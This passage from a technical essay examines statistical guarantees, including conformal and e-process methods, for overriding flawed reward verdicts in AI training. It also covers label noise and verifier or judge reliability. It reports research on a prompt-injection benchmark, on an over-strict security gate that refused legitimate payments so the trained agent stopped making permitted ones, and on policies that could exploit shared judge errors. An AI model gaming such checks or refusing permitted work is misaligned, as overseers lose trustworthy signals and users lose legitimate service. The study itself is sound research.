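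Forcing the average close to its target can make individual rounds worse. Over 10,000 independent rounds, a perfectly calibrated 5% error rate would produce 500 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. With a constant step size, adaptive conformal inference keeps the total within a fixed distance of the target however long the run lasts. It therefore has to tighten the threshold after bad luck and loosen it after good luck, even when nothing has changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that no method can avoid this problem if its average must approach the target faster than 1/√T. Shrinking the steps over time reduces the oscillation, but the threshold then reacts more slowly to a new policy.

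A developer can undo some of the effects of wrong overrides. If a review finds too many in the last 50 batches, the developer can restore a saved copy of the model and repeat those batches with a stricter threshold. This removes the effect of those mistakes on the weights, but it requires extra training and doesn't address mistakes the reviewer missed. If the developer repeats a stretch until a sample of labels looks good, the version they keep may have passed by luck.

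Testing an update before keeping it avoids some of these problems. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a change to a learning system only when the evidence for it is strong enough to stay within an error allowance for the whole run. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of accepted updates that make an agent worse by more than a set tolerance. Their agent rewrites its own prompts, memory and tools while the underlying model stays fixed. When it kept every change that raised its validation score, 45.6% of those changes were harmful on average, compared with 2.8% under their test. But the tolerance applies to each update separately. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 20 accepted updates that each lose just under a point could together lose almost 20 points.

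### Betting against an unsafe threshold

An *e-process* offers a way to check the evidence after every label. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that a threshold is unsafe, meaning that its selective risk is at least r. After each labelled override, the gambler's capital is multiplied by:

1 − λ(w − r)

Here w is 1 for a wrong override and 0 for a correct one, and the stake λ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − r). The gambler must choose the stake before seeing the label. If the threshold is unsafe, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average.

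With a 25% limit and a stake of 2/3, each right override multiplies the capital by 7/6 and each wrong one halves it. A short run might go like this:

| Labelled overrides so far | Wrong so far | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.52 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 13 | 1 | 3.18 |
| 25 | 1 | 20.2 |

*Ville's inequality* limits how often an unsafe threshold can produce such a run:

P(capital ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

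To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The expected capital is still at most 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) states the same principle for fair bets, where the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most 1/2.

The developer can therefore check the capital after every label and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. The earlier binomial tests don't allow this, because the developer must fix the number of labels in advance. A developer who ran those tests after 11, 18 and 23 overrides, the minimum sample sizes given earlier for a 25% limit, would approve a threshold with a true risk of 25% about 8% of the time.

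Checking at any time usually requires more labels. With a stake of 2/3, capital reaches 20 after 20 overrides without a mistake. With the largest possible stake, 4/3, it reaches 20 after only 11, the same number the binomial test requires, but a single mistake at that stake permanently reduces the capital to zero. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a developer who commits to a maximum number of labels can use a boundary below 1/δ.

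None of this requires exchangeability. The policy may change after every label and in response to earlier overrides, as long as the next override still has a probability of at least r of being wrong whenever the threshold is unsafe. The null hypothesis is that the threshold has been unsafe in *every* round so far, so rejecting it shows only that the threshold was safe in at least one round, not that it is safe now.

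### Conformal Selective Acting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, May 2026) applies these bets to a language model that keeps learning after deployment. In each round, the model answers a question, the system releases or withholds the answer, and a verifier marks it right or wrong. The aim is to limit the share of released answers that are marked wrong. In an override process, a released answer corresponds to an override, and a released wrong answer to a wrong override.

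In those terms, the method works as follows:

1. Fix a list of m candidate thresholds, and give each a capital of 1.
2. When a rollout arrives, label it, and update the capital of every threshold that it exceeds.
3. Choose each threshold's next stake from its own record, staking more if few of its overrides have been wrong.
4. Certify a threshold when its capital reaches 2m/δ.
5. Override above the loosest certified threshold, or make no overrides if there is none.

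The larger boundary corrects for testing m thresholds at once. With 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, the capital must reach 600. Under the published stake formula, this is slow when the limit is strict. A threshold needs 62 labelled overrides with no mistakes at a 25% limit, and about 2,300 at a 5% limit. Betting the formula's maximum stake every time would reduce the 2,300 to 247. A developer would want a different formula for strict limits, and the guarantee allows any stake within the permitted range.

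Khosravi and Huo also bound how long a safe threshold waits for its certificate. For a suitable fixed stake, the expected wait is at most:

4 × [ln(2m/δ) + 1] / η²

The margin η is the gap between the limit and the threshold's actual risk, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the system acts. In a simple case where the system acts every round, provably no test can improve the bound's dependence on η and δ by more than a constant factor. Because overrides are rare and rollouts below the threshold leave the capital unchanged, it makes more sense to count only rollouts above it. If 10% of overrides are wrong and the limit is 25%, the bound is then about 1,300 overrides. That is pessimistic, since the capital's average growth rate under the published formula suggests about 180 overrides, or 7,000 rollouts at the earlier override rate of 2.58%.

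The main theorem concerns the observed share of overrides that are wrong. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, at every round T simultaneously:

wrong share ≤ r + ν + c₁√(L/N) + c₂L/N

N is the number of overrides so far, L is a slowly growing logarithmic term, c₁ and c₂ are unspecified constants, and ν is an average allowance for drift. The terms that shrink as N grows allow for chance variation. Even for a single N fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence would allow 12 percentage points for chance variation at 100 overrides and 1.2 points at 10,000. If the threshold in use is safe, however, the underlying risk is within the limit from the first override. This suits training much better than a guarantee that early mistakes will average out.

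### When a certificate goes stale

Without any assumption about drift, the result guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no threshold is certified before the first round in which it is safe. This holds for any finite number of labels and almost any way of updating the policy. The main theorem is broader, but it depends on safe thresholds staying safe, or becoming unsafe only by an amount that ν covers.

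Training can easily violate that condition, as in the earlier example where selective risk rose from 20% to 50%. The basic algorithm never withdraws a certificate, so the process would keep using the threshold. With a 20% limit, ν would have to be at least 30 percentage points.

A second version of the algorithm withdraws all certificates on a fixed schedule and starts again, much like periodic recalibration. Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting every 200 to 500 rounds if the policy changes quickly, and estimate that recertification takes 100 to 400 rounds. Overrides would need much longer periods because so few rollouts count toward certification. The required capital also grows with each restart. With 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, the threshold with a 10% risk would need about 170 labelled overrides in the first period and 340 in the twentieth. Within each period, the method still assumes that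 safe thresholds stay nearly safe.

A developer could add an alarm by betting in the opposite direction, which uses the same mathematics but is not part of the published method. At a 25% limit, each wrong override would double the capital and each right one would cut it by a third. If the risk jumped to 50% just as the bet began, the capital would reach 20 after about 21 overrides on average. The alarm limits how long a stale threshold stays in use but cannot prevent the first mistakes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) takes a related approach by bounding selective risk over a window of cases.

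Two other assumptions are easier to handle. First, the policy and the score must be fixed before each round, and the round's results may affect only later rounds. Ordinary batch training can meet this condition, even if the score comes from the policy's current activations. Second, placing separate bets within a round treats their results as independent. If one faulty test led to eight right overrides for the same prompt, separate bets at a stake of 2/3 would multiply the capital by 3.4. Placing one bet per prompt, on the average of the eight results, avoids treating them as independent.

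Second, the theorem assumes that risk never falls as the threshold loosens. Khosravi and Huo adjust the score on held-out data to satisfy this assumption, but it could fail under a later policy. The assumption seems unnecessary for the basic safety result, because each threshold must be certified separately.

### Experiments with a model that keeps learning

Khosravi and Huo ran five live experiments with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematical, medical, scientific and legal questions. After every 100 questions, they fine-tuned the model on answers that the verifier had accepted. The models answered 10,300 questions in total. The researchers then replayed each experiment's results 20 times, in shuffled order and with five passes through the data.

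The limits on wrong answers ranged from 15% to 40%. The method released between 52% and 91% of answers, and the final share of wrong ones was below the limit in every experiment. On the legal questions, it was 28.5% against a limit of 35%. With adaptive conformal inference, the running share crossed the limit in all 20 replays of four experiments. That method's theorem concerns errors as a share of all rounds, so this result doesn't contradict it.

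The paper reports no violations for its method in the 100 replays, but the count is lenient. It starts only after 500 released answers, and in the mathematics experiment it excludes excursions within the theorem's allowance for chance. In that experiment, the running share of wrong answers reached 57.7% in at least one replay, against a limit of 40%. Hoeffding's inequality would allow about five percentage points for chance at 500 answers, with 90% confidence.

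Shuffling also weakens the experiments as a test of drift, because it mixes answers from early and late versions of the model and so makes each pass exchangeable again. In the original order of the mathematics experiment, the loosest safe threshold became stricter at three of the seven model updates. The researchers estimate the total drift at about 0.40 and treat this as small. But their theory adds the total drift within a period to the risk bound, so a single period with a 40% limit and all of this drift would have a bound of 80%, before any allowance for chance. The researchers set the drift allowance to zero in their experiments.

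The method didn't influence training in these experiments either, because the model learned from verified answers whether or not the system released them. The experiments therefore leave out the feedback that makes overrides difficult. A separate test used fixed answers in 16 settings, most of which deliberately put the questions in an awkward order, such as easy ones followed by hard ones. The method had no violations in 160 runs, but it released no answers in 9 of the 16 settings.

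### Labels for cases the process leaves alone

Conformal Selective Acting runs its verifier on every answer, including those it withholds, because it needs those labels to certify a looser threshold. No threshold is certified at the start, so a process that labelled only its own overrides would never start overriding. A reviewer therefore has to label rollouts above the loosest candidate threshold even while the process abstains on them. If that threshold selects 2.58% of rollouts, a run with a million rollouts needs 25,800 labels. The guarantee also concerns the verifier's verdicts, so for overrides it depends on how well the reviewer understands designer intent.

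Random auditing reduces the number of labels requested per rollout. After each rollout above the loosest threshold, the process requests a label with probability π. To compensate, it divides each audited result by π and reduces the maximum stake in proportion. Khosravi and Huo prove that the bets remain valid and that, at a constant π, the bound on the expected wait grows by a factor of 1/π. The number of labels needed for a certificate stays about the same, since each audited case provides as much evidence as before. With 10% auditing, certifying the threshold that needed 180 labelled overrides would take about 1,800 candidate overrides, or 70,000 rollouts. The policy may change considerably in that time, which makes drift more of a problem.

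They tested auditing on mathematics problems with a 40% limit, using 2,000 rounds and 20 runs at each audit rate:

| Share audited | First certificate (round) | Share released | Runs that crossed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 92.8% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 86.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 70.6% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 46.7% | 6 of 20 |

The average final share of wrong answers was below the limit at every audit rate. The crossings are consistent with the theorem, which allows for chance, but they show that a run can break a strict limit even when its certificate is valid.

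The coin that decides whether to audit a case has to be independent of whether the override would be right. A reviewer who picks out interesting cases by hand would break this condition. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) lets the audit probability depend on the information available about each case, so a developer could inspect programs with comments about the tests more often. But it controls errors as a share of all cases. When Khosravi and Huo adapted it to medical questions, wrong releases were 12.8% of all answers but 20.6% of those released. An override process would need to combine the 2024 method's flexible auditing with bets on selective risk.

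## Whose labels say what the designer intended

Every bound so far uses a reviewer's labels to determine which overrides count as wrong. If the reviewer misjudges what the designer wanted, a bound that holds for the labels may not hold for the designer's intent.

### What a wrong label does to a bound

Some overrides are wrong although their label calls them right, and others are right although their label calls them wrong. As shares of all overrides:

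true selective risk = measured selective risk + (wrong but labelled right) − (right but labelled wrong)

Measured selective risk is the share of overrides that the reviewer would label wrong. If at most a share η of overrides have an incorrect label, then:

true selective risk ≤ measured selective risk + η

Suppose a reviewer labels 59 overrides and calls them all right. Measured selective risk is then at most 5% at 95% confidence, but if η is 5%, true selective risk could be 10%. If the reviewer instead labels 5,900 overrides and calls them all right, the statistical part of the bound falls to 0.05%, but the total is still 5.05% because more calibration data from the same reviewer cannot reduce η.

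The share η applies only to overrides, which are rare. At the earlier override rate of 2.58%, a reviewer who mislabels 1% of all rollouts could be mislabelling 39% of the overrides, if all the errors fall on overrides.

Random label errors usually make a bound too cautious. If each label is flipped with probability η regardless of the case, and p is the true selective risk:

measured selective risk = p + η(1 − 2p)

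Measured risk is higher than p whenever fewer than half of overrides are wrong. With p = 1% and η = 5%, it is 5.9%, so a good process would fail a 5% limit no matter how many labels the developer collected. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in a question-answering system that can abstain. Flipping 10% of the calibration labels at random cut the share of questions it answered from 84.9% to 8.5%, with no violations of the risk limit. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters a model's claims about images, random flips also lowered the true risk. The paper warns, however, that systematic label bias could select a threshold that is too permissive.

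### Conformal methods for noisy labels

Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, give a condition for when noise is safe. A conformal threshold calibrated on noisy labels still covers the true label at the intended rate if, for every value t:

P(noisy score ≤ t) ≤ P(clean score ≤ t)

The noise must tend to raise the calibration scores. In one test, a single annotator's labels for small photographs differed from the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. Calibrating on that annotator's labels with a 90% coverage target covered the majority label about 93% of the time.

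The condition also applies to the false-override rate, where the calibration scores come from cases labelled sound. With 979 sound cases and a 1% limit, the threshold is the ninth-highest score. If a misleading comment leads the reviewer to label the ten highest-scoring sound programs as departures, those ten drop out of the calibration set and the threshold falls to the 19th-highest of the original scores. The false-override rate then rises from 0.9% to 1.9%, although only about 1% of the labels are wrong. If the reviewer instead labels ten high-scoring departures as sound, the threshold rises and the process makes fewer overrides, both correct and false.

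Einbinder and colleagues also describe annotators who label a rare abnormal medical case as normal, which can make prediction sets exclude the true label too often. A reviewer who usually trusts the tests would similarly label departures as sound. These labels make bounds on wrong overrides more cautious but hide missed departures.

No method works for every type of label noise. Einbinder and colleagues prove that for any noise that changes the distribution of labels, some score function makes coverage worse. If the total-variation distance between the noisy and clean label distributions is at most ε, a method run at error level α has a true error of at most about α + 2ε. When α and ε are both 1%, the true error is at most about 3%. ε is hard to estimate because the developer never sees the clean labels.

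Other methods are meant to recover decisions lost to excess caution. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) adjusts the calibration for random label contamination. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) removes the effect of noise on long-run coverage, but only if the noise is uniform across labels and its rate is known. The noise is unlikely to be uniform when it comes from a reviewer misunderstanding the designer.

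### An automatic verifier as the source

A program can easily label every rollout, but its rules may not match what the designer intended. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) shows how this affects training, using experiments on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs tasks such as sending money or booking a hotel while some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions. A program called a gate checks each action against rules compiled from a written security policy. One rule forbids payments to anyone who is neither named by the user nor listed in the account records.

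The gate found violations in 71 of the 570 training runs that completed their task. In 26 of those 71, it had refused an action the user had legitimately requested. Yu's method excluded all 71 from the examples it trained the agent to imitate, which resembles a downward override. If the gate also supplied the calibration labels, all 71 exclusions would count as correct and measured selective risk would be zero. But at least 26 of the exclusions (37%) were wrong, so η is at least 37%, and all of it adds to the true risk.

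Training reduced the share of held-out runs with violations from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. But the same gate counted the violations, so the drop in violations can't be used to find faults in the gate's rules. Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding guarded actions altogether. In one trained model, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. The gate had refused every payment that succeeded in the training runs, so the agent had no approved example to learn from.

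Yu describes a verifiable reward as "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent". He recommends that, before training, the developer replay the untrained model's runs through the gate and look for refusals of actions the task required. This check identified the faulty rules, but the reported training used them unchanged. A running guarantee that takes its labels from a verifier needs the same check.

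### The designer's own ruling

People who own a codebase don't always repeat their own decisions, so even asking the designer, which seems the most direct solution, can produce inconsistent labels. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for a coding benchmark. After adjusting for noise in the reviews, METR found that about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

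To measure that noise, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. If these decisions served as labels for upward overrides, a process that credited only patches of this quality would have a measured selective risk of about 32% and fail a 25% limit. The maintainers rejected some of the patches because they were reviewing old versions of the code without their usual automatic checks. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many disagreements concerned final details.

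The labels also depend on what the designer is asked. Maintainers rejected some working patches for poor style, so "would you merge this?" produces the wrong labels if the reward was meant to measure only whether code works. A designer who wants maintainable code would need to be asked that question.

### Several annotators

Several reviewers can correct each other's mistakes, but they may interpret the task differently. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task. The engineers identified 249 tasks as broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. The largest difference was over tests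 that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. A downward override responds to that fault, so the choice of labeller would change which overrides count as right.

Majority voting hides disagreement among reviewers. Suppose that three of five reviewers approve every override and two object. The measured selective risk is zero with majority-vote labels, but it would be 40% in expectation if a reviewer chosen at random labeled each override.

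*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap in diagnosing skin conditions. Prediction sets calibrated on voted labels for 72% coverage fell short by 10% on average when measured against the experts' full range of opinions. The paper's alternative, *Monte Carlo conformal prediction*, draws each calibration label at random in proportion to those opinions. In the example with five reviewers, an override would have a 60% chance of being labeled "right".

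With one draw per case, the usual 1 − α guarantee holds because the labelled cases and the new case remain exchangeable. Several draws per case make the result depend less on chance, but they put copies of the same case in the calibration set. This lowers the proven coverage to 1 − 2α, although measured coverage stayed near 1 − α. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses the same problem with e-values, the measure of evidence behind the earlier betting method.

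Stutz and colleagues' guarantee assumes exchangeable cases and a chosen way of combining opinions, and it applies to the combined opinions, which may differ from the truth. For overrides, voting makes sense if the designer had a clear intention and reviewers make independent mistakes about it. Sampling from the reviewers' opinions is better if they disagree because the prompt supports more than one reading.

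### A language-model judge

A language model can judge far more cases than people can. Jung and colleagues use people's labels to calibrate when to trust the model's verdicts, and they also change how they measure its confidence. They show the model five example preferences from each of five annotators, ask for a verdict in the style of each, and average the resulting probabilities. Disagreement among these simulated annotators lowers the confidence. On one set of comparisons between chatbot answers, this method reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095.

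On Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' comparisons between chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people in 77.8% of cases when it judged every case. With an 85% agreement target and 500 calibration labels, the full system judged 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits, consistent with its 90% guarantee. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of these judgements, and cheaper models made the rest. The success rate stayed above 90% when the calibration and test answers came from different chatbots. None of those chatbots was being trained against the judge, so these results are limited evidence about overrides.

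"Agreement with people" meant different things in the two main tests. Several people had labelled each comparison of summaries, so the guarantee covered agreement with their majority. Each Chatbot Arena comparison had only one person's label, so the guarantee covered agreement with that user. An override process would need labels from the designer, or from people who have shown that they can predict the designer's rulings.

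### When the designer never considered the case

Sometimes there is no intention for a label to record. Suppose a tool adds a test that passes an empty list to the median function and expects 0. A program that raises an error fails the test. If the designer never thought about empty lists, an upward override is neither right nor wrong.

The developer could ask the designer now, but the answer would be a new decision, and it might depend on which program the designer saw first. The developer can decide in advance to count such answers as the designer's intent, but the guarantee then applies to what the designer says when asked. Inverse reward design can consider several possible intentions and plan for the worst case, whereas an ordinary calibration label records only one.

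Reviewers can use a third label, "undetermined", instead of inventing an answer. A bound on selective risk should count these overrides as wrong, because the process changed a verdict without support from the designer's intention. Suppose a reviewer checks 60 overrides and labels 4 wrong and 8 undetermined. Counting all 12 as wrong gives the earlier p-value of 0.23, so the process fails the test for a 25% limit. If the undetermined cases were dropped, the process would pass easily with 4 mistakes in 52, and it could then override freely wherever the designer had no view.

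A reviewer should look for other evidence before labeling a case undetermined. In OpenAI's audit, agents inspected the surrounding code to separate ambiguities that a programmer could resolve from requirements that nobody could have inferred. A judge's confidence may also help find undetermined cases. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions per comparison. On average, 90.2% of people sided with the majority on cases the system judged, compared with 81.5% on cases where it abstained. But agreement doesn't establish what the designer intended, because reviewers can all prefer an answer the designer never considered.

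### When one judge supplies both the score and the labels

If the same model determines the evidence score and labels the calibration cases, the measured error rate can miss its mistakes. Suppose a judge model makes the decisions in the earlier example of 10,000 rollouts and then labels them. It makes 160 correct overrides and 98 wrong ones, and misses 40 departures, so it misclassifies only 138 rollouts and is 98.6% accurate. But because it labels all 258 of its own overrides as correct, the measured selective risk is zero when the true selective risk is 38%.

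A second judge with the same error rates, but whose mistakes were independent of the first judge's, would correctly label about 97 of the 98 wrong overrides. It would also mislabel about 32 of the 160 right ones as wrong. Measured selective risk would then be 50%, which is a safe error because it overstates the true risk of about 38%.

Real judges are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models on 1,000 items. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent judges is:

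k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/4.13). All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none. A policy in training could learn to exploit a shared pattern like this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

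Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has a judge compare two answers in both orders and averages the results. This reduces position bias directly, but it doesn't address a false belief that the judge holds regardless of the order.

Human labels on a random sample of overrides can reveal shared errors, but then the judge's labels add little. Bounding η at 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 human labels with no errors by the judge. If those labels also show no wrong overrides, they alone bound selective risk at 5%. The judge is probably more useful as part of the evidence score, where it can block doubtful overrides before a person labels the rest. The person should decide before reading the judge's explanation, as OpenAI's engineers did with the automatic analysis, so that the judge's errors don't carry over into the human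 labels.
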